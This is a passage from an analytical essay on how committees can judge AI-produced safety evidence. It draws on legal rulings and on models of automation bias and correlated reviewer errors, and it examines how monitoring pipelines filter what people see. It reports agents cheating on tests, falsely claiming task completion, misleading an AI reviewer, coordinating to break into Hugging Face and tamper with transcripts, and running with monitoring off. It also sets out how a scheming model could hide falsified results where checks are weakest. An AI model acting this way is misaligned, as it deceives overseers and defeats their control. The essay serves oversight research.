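In Houston, the right belonged to the people affected by the decision. An outsider whom the new model might harm has no comparable standing before the committee, so a committee member would have to represent her interests. That member could start by insisting that the company keep all 4,000 records, the test environments and the exact version of the monitor, so that someone who hopes for a different result can rerun the test. A rerun would expose errors in running the test or counting the results, but it would repeat any mistake in the test's design.

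Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The German credit agency SCHUFA sent a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The EU judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it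 did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

If the committee's members almost always go along with the AI system, this reasoning would place the decision at the fourth step of the chain, where the system writes "deploy". That helps correct for looking only at who signed. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Approval counts alone would hardly distinguish committees A and B in the earlier example, although B was far better at stopping unsound proposals. The judgment also sets no threshold for "strongly".

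*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, further clarified what the company behind such a score must explain to the person scored. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on each side.

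The committee could use this kind of explanation, which requires no access to a model's internals. The company can give the drafting system altered figures, such as 30 or 300 cases of tampering instead of the 3 the monitor reported, and see whether the draft still recommends deployment. If the recommendation stays the same however the figures change, the evidence had little influence on it. This test can't show whether 3 was the right number.

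### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act makes the most direct attempt to require human control by law. Under Article 14, anyone who supplies a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

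These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Writing code inside an AI company is not on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the committee's model. US state laws on frontier AI come closer to covering it. Article 14 also has a more basic limit as a template, because it concerns what overseers are able to do, and a committee that is able to disregard every recommendation might never do so. Ryan, Porter and Fearnley (2025) describe a related danger in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, that a human in the loop may be unfairly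 blamed after an accident. If a company appoints an overseer who can't tell good output from bad, it can hold that person responsible but gains little other benefit.

American federal courts have a more demanding test for expert evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering an AI system's output without an expert, perhaps through a witness who merely "pressed the button", in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). To prevent this, the committee, which drafts changes to these rules, proposed a new Rule 707. It would apply the same four requirements to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person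 gave it.

The version redrafted in May 2026 goes further into how a party could meet them. It "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof only in exceptional circumstances. An accompanying note suggests what a judge should consider:

- whether the developer or others have validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
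- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it and have access to it
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

The note also covers systems that nobody can explain, for which the judge should usually find that the party offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how the developers trained the system and by establishing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. The Advisory Committee still worries about such evidence once it is admitted, because nobody can cross-examine software. It suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that output is reliable just because a machine produced it. English courts, by contrast, start by presuming that a computer was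 working correctly.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not law and may never be. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Advisory Committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the original proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. Critics said that the rule might cover ordinary material such as location data, and that hiring technical experts would favour the richer side. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee decided not to advance the rule for the time being. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts invited to a meeting in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck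 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) was describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

Even if abandoned, the draft would still supply good questions about page 23. Someone would have to appear before the five members and explain why they should believe the monitor's count. She would have to show that the company had validated the monitor on runs like these and that people outside the team had tried to fool it. If she couldn't, the members would treat the rate of tampering as unknown. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on whoever presents the evidence.

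### The missing expert

All these tests rely on a person who can explain the evidence to whoever doubts it. The Secretary of Agriculture could confer with the examiner who had heard the witnesses. Trans Union's directors could have hired a banker and asked her questions. In Houston the obstacle was secrecy, and people at SAS could presumably have explained a teacher's score to her. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives the customer a right to an explanation on the assumption that the company can produce one. But there may be no one who can explain a monitor's verdict on a record, however good the committee's questions are.

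Only the draft of Rule 707 addresses this directly, by accepting evidence of a low error rate in place of an explanation. That works well for a system that compares fingerprints, because examiners can collect thousands of prints whose owners they know. It works less well for the committee's monitor, whose error rate is known only for the kinds of tampering that people thought to label. The draft still calls for an expert to explain how the developers trained the system. If AI agents did much of the training work, that explanation may be another report that she did not write herself.

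Hill's approach to the problem depends less on finding an explainer. It focuses on the "formation-authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that a decision needs and the grounds that the person authorising it can reach, understand and challenge. Even an opaque system can leave a small gap if its validation results, limits and open doubts reach the approver in a usable form, and a fully explainable system can leave a large one if they do not. On this account, the members should worry at least as much about what the 40 pages omit as about how the monitor works internally.

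Courts also usually can't assess discriminating power, the ability to tell sound models from unsound ones. A court usually has one decision in front of it and a record of how the decision-maker reached it. It can learn from these that the members had authority, received reasons and took their time, but not whether they would have approved an unsound model on the same day after the same discussion. In *SCHUFA*, the judges considered how often lenders followed the score across many cases, but had no need to ask how often the lenders had been right to follow it.

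## How AI systems produce safety evidence, and how it can be wrong

A committee that follows an AI-written report, like a lender who follows a credit score, does well only if what it follows is good. AI systems did most of the work behind the 40-page report. People make mistakes in such work too, but AI systems make some that people don't expect, and an AI-written draft can make people worse at noticing what is missing.

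### What AI systems now contribute

A safety assessment normally starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong and how. Engineers write these for cars, robots and chemical plants, and since 2024 many studies have tried using language models to draft them. Usually the AI writes the analysis and people check it, according to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026).

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes agents at AI companies that generate test environments, watch other models' outputs for bad behaviour and search for training methods that improve safety scores. People still choose the targets and put the evidence together, but even an agent with a routine job makes many small judgements. An agent told to provoke bad behaviour decides which behaviours to look for,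 how to build the environment, how to interpret each run and how to present the result. A committee member who reads "3 of 4,000" doesn't see those choices.

Some of the most specific accounts come from Anthropic. Its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged that staff used the model heavily to generate data as well as code. By August, SiliconANGLE reported, the company's researchers were using an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5 for the same work and other engineering tasks.

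Claude Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of Anthropic's August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. It was probably worth doing, because no employee could search that much material so quickly, but it didn't replace an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the report and had not done so.

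METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported the section's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic has since said that its most concrete task-based evaluations have begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer register improvements in the models (Benzinga, 2026).

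### What an AI-written list does to the person checking it

Siddique argues that starting from an AI-written list of hazards narrows what an engineer considers, an effect the paper calls the "competence shadow". Siddique models four causes of this effect and assigns each a number between 0 and 1 for how much of her ability the engineer retains.

- Scope framing (α = 0.8). The list sets the categories she thinks in. If an analysis of a care robot is all about collisions and mechanical failures, she may never consider how a person with dementia would react to the robot. She can still reach 80% of the hazards.
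- Attention (β = 0.3). Checking the items on a list is a bounded task with visible progress, while searching for missing ones is open-ended. She spends 70% of her effort on checking and has 30% left for the search.
- Self-doubt (η = 0.7). When she finds a hazard that the AI didn't list, she wonders whether she is wrong. She keeps 70% of such findings.
- Time pressure (γ = 0.6). Managers see that the AI produced a draft in minutes, so they cut the schedule from 40 hours to 24.

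Siddique treats the four effects as separate and multiplies them. The product, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, is about 0.10, so the reviewer has about a tenth of her normal chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed.

The model then compares four ways of dividing the work. Let $q_h$ be the chance that a person working alone finds a given hazard, $q_{AI}$ the AI's chance, and $k$ the number of people. Each formula gives $Q$, the expected share of all hazards that the final analysis includes.

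If the AI writes the list and people review it, the result is whatever the AI found plus whatever the reviewers can still add:

$$Q_1 = q_{AI} + (1-q_{AI})\left[1-(1-\alpha\beta\eta\gamma\, q_h)^k\right]$$

If everyone works separately and a lead analyst merges the lists, nobody sees the AI's draft while thinking, so framing, attention and self-doubt drop out. The main remaining danger is that everyone overlooks the same thing:

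$$Q_2 = 1-\rho\, q_s-(1-\rho)(1-q_h)^k(1-q_{AI})$$

Here $\rho$ measures how closely the analysts' errors are linked, and $q_s$ is the chance of a shared blind spot.

A team can also restrict the AI to formatting, cross-references and other paperwork. The result is then as good as the person's own work, minus a small loss if some of the safety reasoning slips into the AI's share. That happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and affects a fraction $\delta$ of the hazards:

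$$Q_3 = q_h(1-\varepsilon\delta)$$

Or the person can write her list first and then ask the AI for gaps. The AI can add hazards that she missed, to the extent that her list doesn't constrain its search (a loss of $r$) and that she accepts its suggestions (with probability $a$):

$$Q_4 = q_h + (1-q_h)\,a\,(1-r)\,q_{AI}$$

Suppose the committee's new model has 100 real hazards. In Siddique's example, a person working alone would find 85 of them and an AI would find 65. If she reviews the AI's list instead, she starts with those 65 and has about a 9% chance of spotting each of the other 35. She adds about 3, so the final list has about 68 hazards, 17 fewer than she would have found alone.

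Suppose she and the AI work separately and merge their lists. If their misses were unrelated, both would overlook only about 5 hazards (15% of 35%), and the merged list would have 95. Siddique assumes that $\rho$ is 0.3 and $q_s$ is 0.4, which adds 12 hazards that everyone overlooks and brings the list down to 84.

| Way of dividing the work, with one person | Hazards found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person works alone | 85 |
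| Person reviews the AI's list | 68 |
| Both work separately, then merge | 84 |
| AI does only the paperwork | 84 |
| Person goes first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90 |

Siddique's headline comparison gives 68% for one reviewer and 88% for three people working separately, but the two sides differ in size. With three people on each side, the formulas give 73% and 88%. The example also applies time pressure only to the reviewer, although restoring her full schedule raises her figure by just two points, to 70%.

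The 84 for merged lists can't be quite right either, because a merged list is never shorter than either list that went into it, and the person alone found 85. The formula seems to count shared blind spots twice, since the misses behind her 85 already include them. Correcting this would strengthen the case for working separately. The 90 in the last row deserves less weight, since that formula has no term for hazards that both the person and the AI overlook.

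All of these numbers are estimates. Siddique says that nobody has measured the values in safety engineering, and chose ones that seemed consistent with research on automation bias. The general conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. Reviewing the AI's list would be as good as working alone only if the reviewer kept about two-thirds of her normal ability to find what the AI missed. Siddique guesses that she keeps a tenth, and reviewing would still be worse if she kept half.

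The conclusion is more sensitive to the quality of the AI. If the AI found more than about 84% of hazards, a person reviewing its list would do better than a person alone. (The paper gives this threshold as 74%, but its own formula gives 84%.) Siddique cites several measurements of AI hazard analyses:

- In 2023, Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses.
- In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions listed by ChatGPT-4 needed correction by an expert.
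- In 2025, Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on a method used in process plants, and between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid.

The tasks differ, so these figures don't show a decline, and current AI models may well do better. The figures measure the share of the AI's output that was good, whereas $q_{AI}$ is the share of real hazards that the AI found. Nobody can measure $q_{AI}$ directly before deployment, because nobody has a complete list of the hazards.

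The committee can act on the argument without knowing the values. Before anyone opens the draft, two members could each write down what worries them about the new model, which would take an afternoon. Siddique points out that they can't get the same assurance by studying the finished report, because a list people thought through can look identical to one they merely accepted.

### When reviewers miss the same things

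Shared blind spots accounted for the difference between 95 hazards and 84 in the example, and they affect any second opinion. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in the reports they read. If their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, and 1% of flaws get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both. The company can't detect this overlap by testing the reviewers separately, because each still catches 90%.

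Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI judges share their errors. Across ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

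Each additional judge helps less than the one before. At this level of correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only when the judges' shared errors were ignored.

At the measured average correlation of 0.21, about 2.9% of flaws would get past both of the reviewers who each miss 10%, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. The 6% in the example would require a correlation of about 0.56. The measured average is well below that, but it covers a mixed group of judges and may understate the correlation between the committee's agents and monitor, which come from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models with the same developer or base architecture. It also found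 higher correlation between models that were individually more accurate. If a company replaces both its agents and its monitor with better models, each could therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors could be common to both.

Using a different kind of AI reviewer may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", a separate kind of AI judge, and found that their errors were correlated too. The correlation remained when each vendor's more expensive tier was used. The human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed with one another, and the study could not separate the effect of this disagreement from the effects of shared training or an overly literal reading of the instructions. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be fair readings of an unclear rule. Even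 so, if a committee's rule against tampering is similarly unclear, its AI reviewers could all interpret it in the same unintended way.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. The company could do this fairly cheaply by giving its monitor and its second AI reviewer the same records with known flaws and counting how many flaws both miss.

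Pieces of evidence can share a weakness even if no reviewer makes a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each giving some reason to think that the next model isn't scheming. To use invented numbers, suppose the model is scheming and each paper still has a 50% chance of looking reassuring. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten look reassuring is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave, and would all look reassuring if that theory were wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the chance that all ten look reassuring is at least 1 in 10.

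A committee with ten such papers in its appendix should therefore ask what the papers have in common. It could have an agent select the two or three most important ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it would then rely on the agent's judgement of what is important.

### The argument over automated safety research

AI companies want to use AI systems for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. If they succeed, committees will have to judge safety methods that AI systems invented and the tests that AI systems ran on them. Researchers disagree about whether this can be done safely.

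The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks "we have a real shot" at safely automating alignment research. His 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people can judge it. The easiest kind to judge, which he calls "number-go-up", only requires checking whether a score improved. In "normal science", researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes new predictions, and humanity has a good record of settling such questions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think about the question, and their record is much weaker.

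Carlsmith expects people to be able to judge much of alignment research because it is normal science. Automated researchers could then do a lot of experimental work on how to evaluate AI output, and people could use the results to judge the conceptual part. People can also evaluate the process that produced the research, for example by studying how a model's behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't. Carlsmith still thinks failure is plausible, because people may be unable to evaluate the work, the models may scheme, or companies may not give the work enough time and money.

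If a company relies on tests to decide whether a new safety method proposed by an AI system works, somebody still needs a reason to believe that the tests would have gone badly if the method were unsafe. If people supply that reason, they need roughly the understanding they would need to approve a method of their own. If the AI supplies it, people have to check an argument that may be hard to follow. Either way, automation can make the search for methods much faster, but the company can't lower its standards for accepting one.

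Bowkis and colleagues are the most pessimistic of these writers, even though they set sabotage aside. They argue that AI systems which aren't scheming could still produce a safety assessment that is compelling and catastrophically wrong. The reason is that the assessment depends on tasks where people's own judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test on a harmless stand-in implies about a dangerous model, and another is combining many related pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Human researchers make errors in these tasks as well, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the errors of AI systems to be harder to find:

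1. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people don't notice.
2. The systems make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
3. Systems with shared training share errors.
4. They produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and links between results become harder to trace.
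5. Some of their arguments may eventually be beyond people's ability to follow.

The paper also cites the companies' own figures on current models. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. People can currently catch many such errors. In most sciences, they would catch the rest later, when other experiments failed. But a company that deploys a dangerous model because of an optimistic assessment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

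The best evidence for the optimists is an Anthropic study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The researchers had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about half an hour and received a score.

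For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had covered. If $s$ is the trained model's result, $s_0$ the untrained model's and 1 a perfect result, then

$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. It also held for almost every failure in an automated audit with longer conversations. For seven of the failures, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had also proposed methods, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an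 early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people favors the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The agents' success on all ten failures is stronger evidence. But people had chosen the failures and validated the benchmarks, so this was close to Carlsmith's easiest kind of research. It supports his optimism about that kind but does little to answer the objection of Bowkis and colleagues, who are worried about questions for which nobody has a trustworthy score. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to such questions, and that the agents have nothing to measure improvement against when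 a failure is unknown.

The study's researchers excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 8, it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method before it ran. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the cases of cheating, so the count would leave out any cheating that the model tends to miss.

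In the study, each agent had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and couldn't change it afterwards. The same safeguard would help the committee. If the company's agents had written down their definition of tampering in advance, the members could be more confident that nobody had adjusted it to arrive at 3.

### Better engineers, worse judges

Much of the worry about approving AI-produced evidence assumes that the systems producing it are more competent than the people approving it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this assumption. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments.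 The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for the conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering was good. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Writers of a safety report would make the same error if they concluded that a model does not commit sabotage because their tests found none.

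The agents' own AI reviewing system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they kept the flawed design. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues don't conclude that the AI reviewers had better judgement than the agents. They couldn't measure how well the system could tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record.

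Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, so the finding probably isn't specific to one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. They also found that although the agents failed, they made no significant attempt to misrepresent their results.

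So the assumption is half right, at least for these models. The systems can do engineering work faster and for longer than anyone on the committee, but they were poor at judging whether that work had answered the question. Experienced approvers can still help by checking whether the tests could support the conclusion at all. But the graders had spent months on the same questions before they read the agents' papers, and the five members may have only a few days.

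A long list of limitations in the 40 pages shouldn't reassure them much either. The AI reviews of the rejected papers listed the decisive faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. One grader wrote that the hedging in the finished paper obscured what the agent had done.

### Evidence that a model has falsified

Most of the errors so far have been unintentional, but a model could also falsify evidence on purpose, and companies now assess this risk. Anthropic's February report considers whether a model used heavily inside a powerful organisation could exploit its access to manipulate decisions. The company did not believe that Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of its own, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it. It called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised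 its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In one such incident at OpenAI, described by Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Although the incident doesn't show that the agents had long-term aims, it does show that a committee can't assume the records behind a number like 3 in 4,000 are intact.

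Any judgement that a model isn't deceptive enough to corrupt the safety evidence depends on evidence that a sufficiently deceptive model could also have corrupted. A company can reduce this circularity with tests that neither the model nor closely related models helped build, run or grade. Simply running more of the usual tests doesn't reduce it.

Carlsmith argues that scheming also raises the standard for checks. Honest errors don't depend on where people are likely to check, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common they are. A scheming model could put its few false results where checking is weakest, or choose not to do good research that it is capable of. If a system falsified one record in 4,000, a member who read 50 at random would have about a 1% chance of opening it.

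Protecting the records therefore matters more here than reading a larger sample of them. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents' access to their hidden benchmark, so they didn't have to trust the agents to leave it alone. The committee could ask whether the company stores the original 4,000 records where neither the new model nor the agents that tested it can change them.

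## What is lost when evidence is filtered and summarised

Even if the company keeps its 4,000 records where no agent can alter them, the five committee members will read only what a monitor selected and another AI system summarised. AI companies now work at a scale that leaves no realistic alternative. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need to read full-time for roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to get through the output. Most of the evidence will therefore never reach the committee, and the members need some idea of whether it would have changed their votes.

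### From raw activity to fifty transcripts

Anthropic has given the most detailed figures on this. They concern transcripts (also called trajectories), each of which records one agent's session, including its instructions and the actions it took. As Pistillo and colleagues report them, Anthropic's monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second automated stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 a week to researchers, who review them by hand. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but the flagging rate implies it:

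$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002}=50\text{ million}\qquad\qquad\frac{100{,}000}{0.001}=100\text{ million}$$

People read 50 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts, or about one in every one to two million.

In June 2026, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* gave a figure of roughly thirty summaries a week. The newer figure of 50 comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The increase may not mean that people now read more, because the first source counts summaries and the second counts trajectories.

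Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 OpenAI post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding trajectories went on to further review. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers what monitors escalated from coding agents, while Anthropic's covers what people read on its most-used internal platform.

Because most sessions are routine, reading 50 a week might be enough if the filters reliably passed on the serious cases. But the second stage keeps only one flag in 2,000, or 50 out of 100,000 a week. If even 1% of the flags were serious, there would be 1,000 serious cases a week, twenty times as many as people read. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps", and no company has published a test of its human reviewers.

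Companies do measure how well some filters work. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude rates each conversation right after answering. On Claude Fable 5, the system catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These are good results for a cheap filter, but they measure agreement with another AI system, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss doesn't lower the 78% figure.

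The false-positive rate also helps explain why companies need a second stage. If the system wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it produces about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. If only 100 of that million are harmful, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and someone has to throw out the rest.

Filters can get worse without anyone intending it. Researchers at Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI warn, in an analysis reported by Help Net Security, that staff tend to trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A new model may also behave differently from its predecessor while the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one. But a company usually has more than one filter. Anthropic's February report listed separate monitoring of code changes and of security, so one filter may still catch an action that another misses.

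### Activity that no filter saw

Some evidence never reaches a monitor. Anthropic's August figures cover only one platform, although the company announced at the end of that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. rud.is notes that the monitoring can also be disabled by simple methods. Anthropic describes these methods only in the unredacted report. At OpenAI, agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

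From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting disabled Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons content on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. The same setting turned off the logging of alerts, according to The Next Web, so reviewers received none. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* describes how Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 reread all 133 million conversations. The model flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. People read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

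How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful exchanges Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and people can't learn that by reading the ones it did flag. If staff read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful, but there could still be more than 130,000 harmful exchanges in the whole set. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it hadn't found were more likely to exist than it had thought before, and it raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

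In other cases the record existed but nobody looked at it. Claude models had reached real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident the company had disclosed, from April 2026, went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started to review the transcripts two days after OpenAI announced a similar failure. It eventually scanned 481 million of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and did not find an incident from January until August.

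That search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, almost 2%, for a closer look. That share is ten to twenty times what Anthropic's monitors flag in an ordinary week. The two figures cover different material, but they suggest how much the number of flags depends on what people set the filter to find.

### Why a summary can't add information but can still help

Let $S$ stand for whether the model is safe, $R$ for the full record of its tests, and $M$ for the report that reaches the committee. If the report's writer worked only from the record, then by a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality,

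$$I(S;M)\le I(S;R)$$

Here $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information between the two, meaning how much a perfect reader of the record would, on average, reduce her uncertainty about whether the model is safe. The report can reduce that uncertainty as much as the record can, but no more, because anyone with the full record could write the report herself and then vote exactly as she would have voted on the report. A perfect reader of the record could therefore tell safe models from unsafe ones at least as well as a committee that relies on the report.

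Suppose the record contains a certain warning sign for 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and the committee refuses approval whenever it sees the sign. With the full record, it approves 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a safe model is 9 times as likely to be approved as an unsafe one. Now suppose the summary's writer omits the sign half the time and never invents one. The committee then sees it for 45% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. It approves 95% of safe models and 55% of unsafe ones, so a safe model is only about 1.7 times as likely to be approved. The committee is as careful as before, but it can't recover the omitted signs by rereading the summary.

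The inequality has an exception when the AI system that summarises the tests has information that isn't in them, for instance that an earlier model showed the same odd pattern before causing trouble. Its summary can then contain more information about safety than the record does. But the extra information is a second piece of evidence, and the committee would want to know where it came from.

More importantly, the theorem applies to a reader with unlimited time, and the committee has a few days. Suppose 3 of the 4,000 records show tampering, and a member has time to read 50. If she picks them at random, she has less than a 4% chance of opening any of the three. If a monitor catches each case with 80% probability and she reads only what it flags, her chance is better than 99%, so she will decide better despite ignoring nearly all of the information in the record.

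This advantage depends entirely on the monitor detecting the kind of tampering that occurred. If it misses that kind altogether, she has no chance of finding those cases among the flagged records, but would still have an almost 4% chance if she read records at random. A sensible reader would therefore spend part of her time on records the monitor did not flag.

### Three summaries in a row

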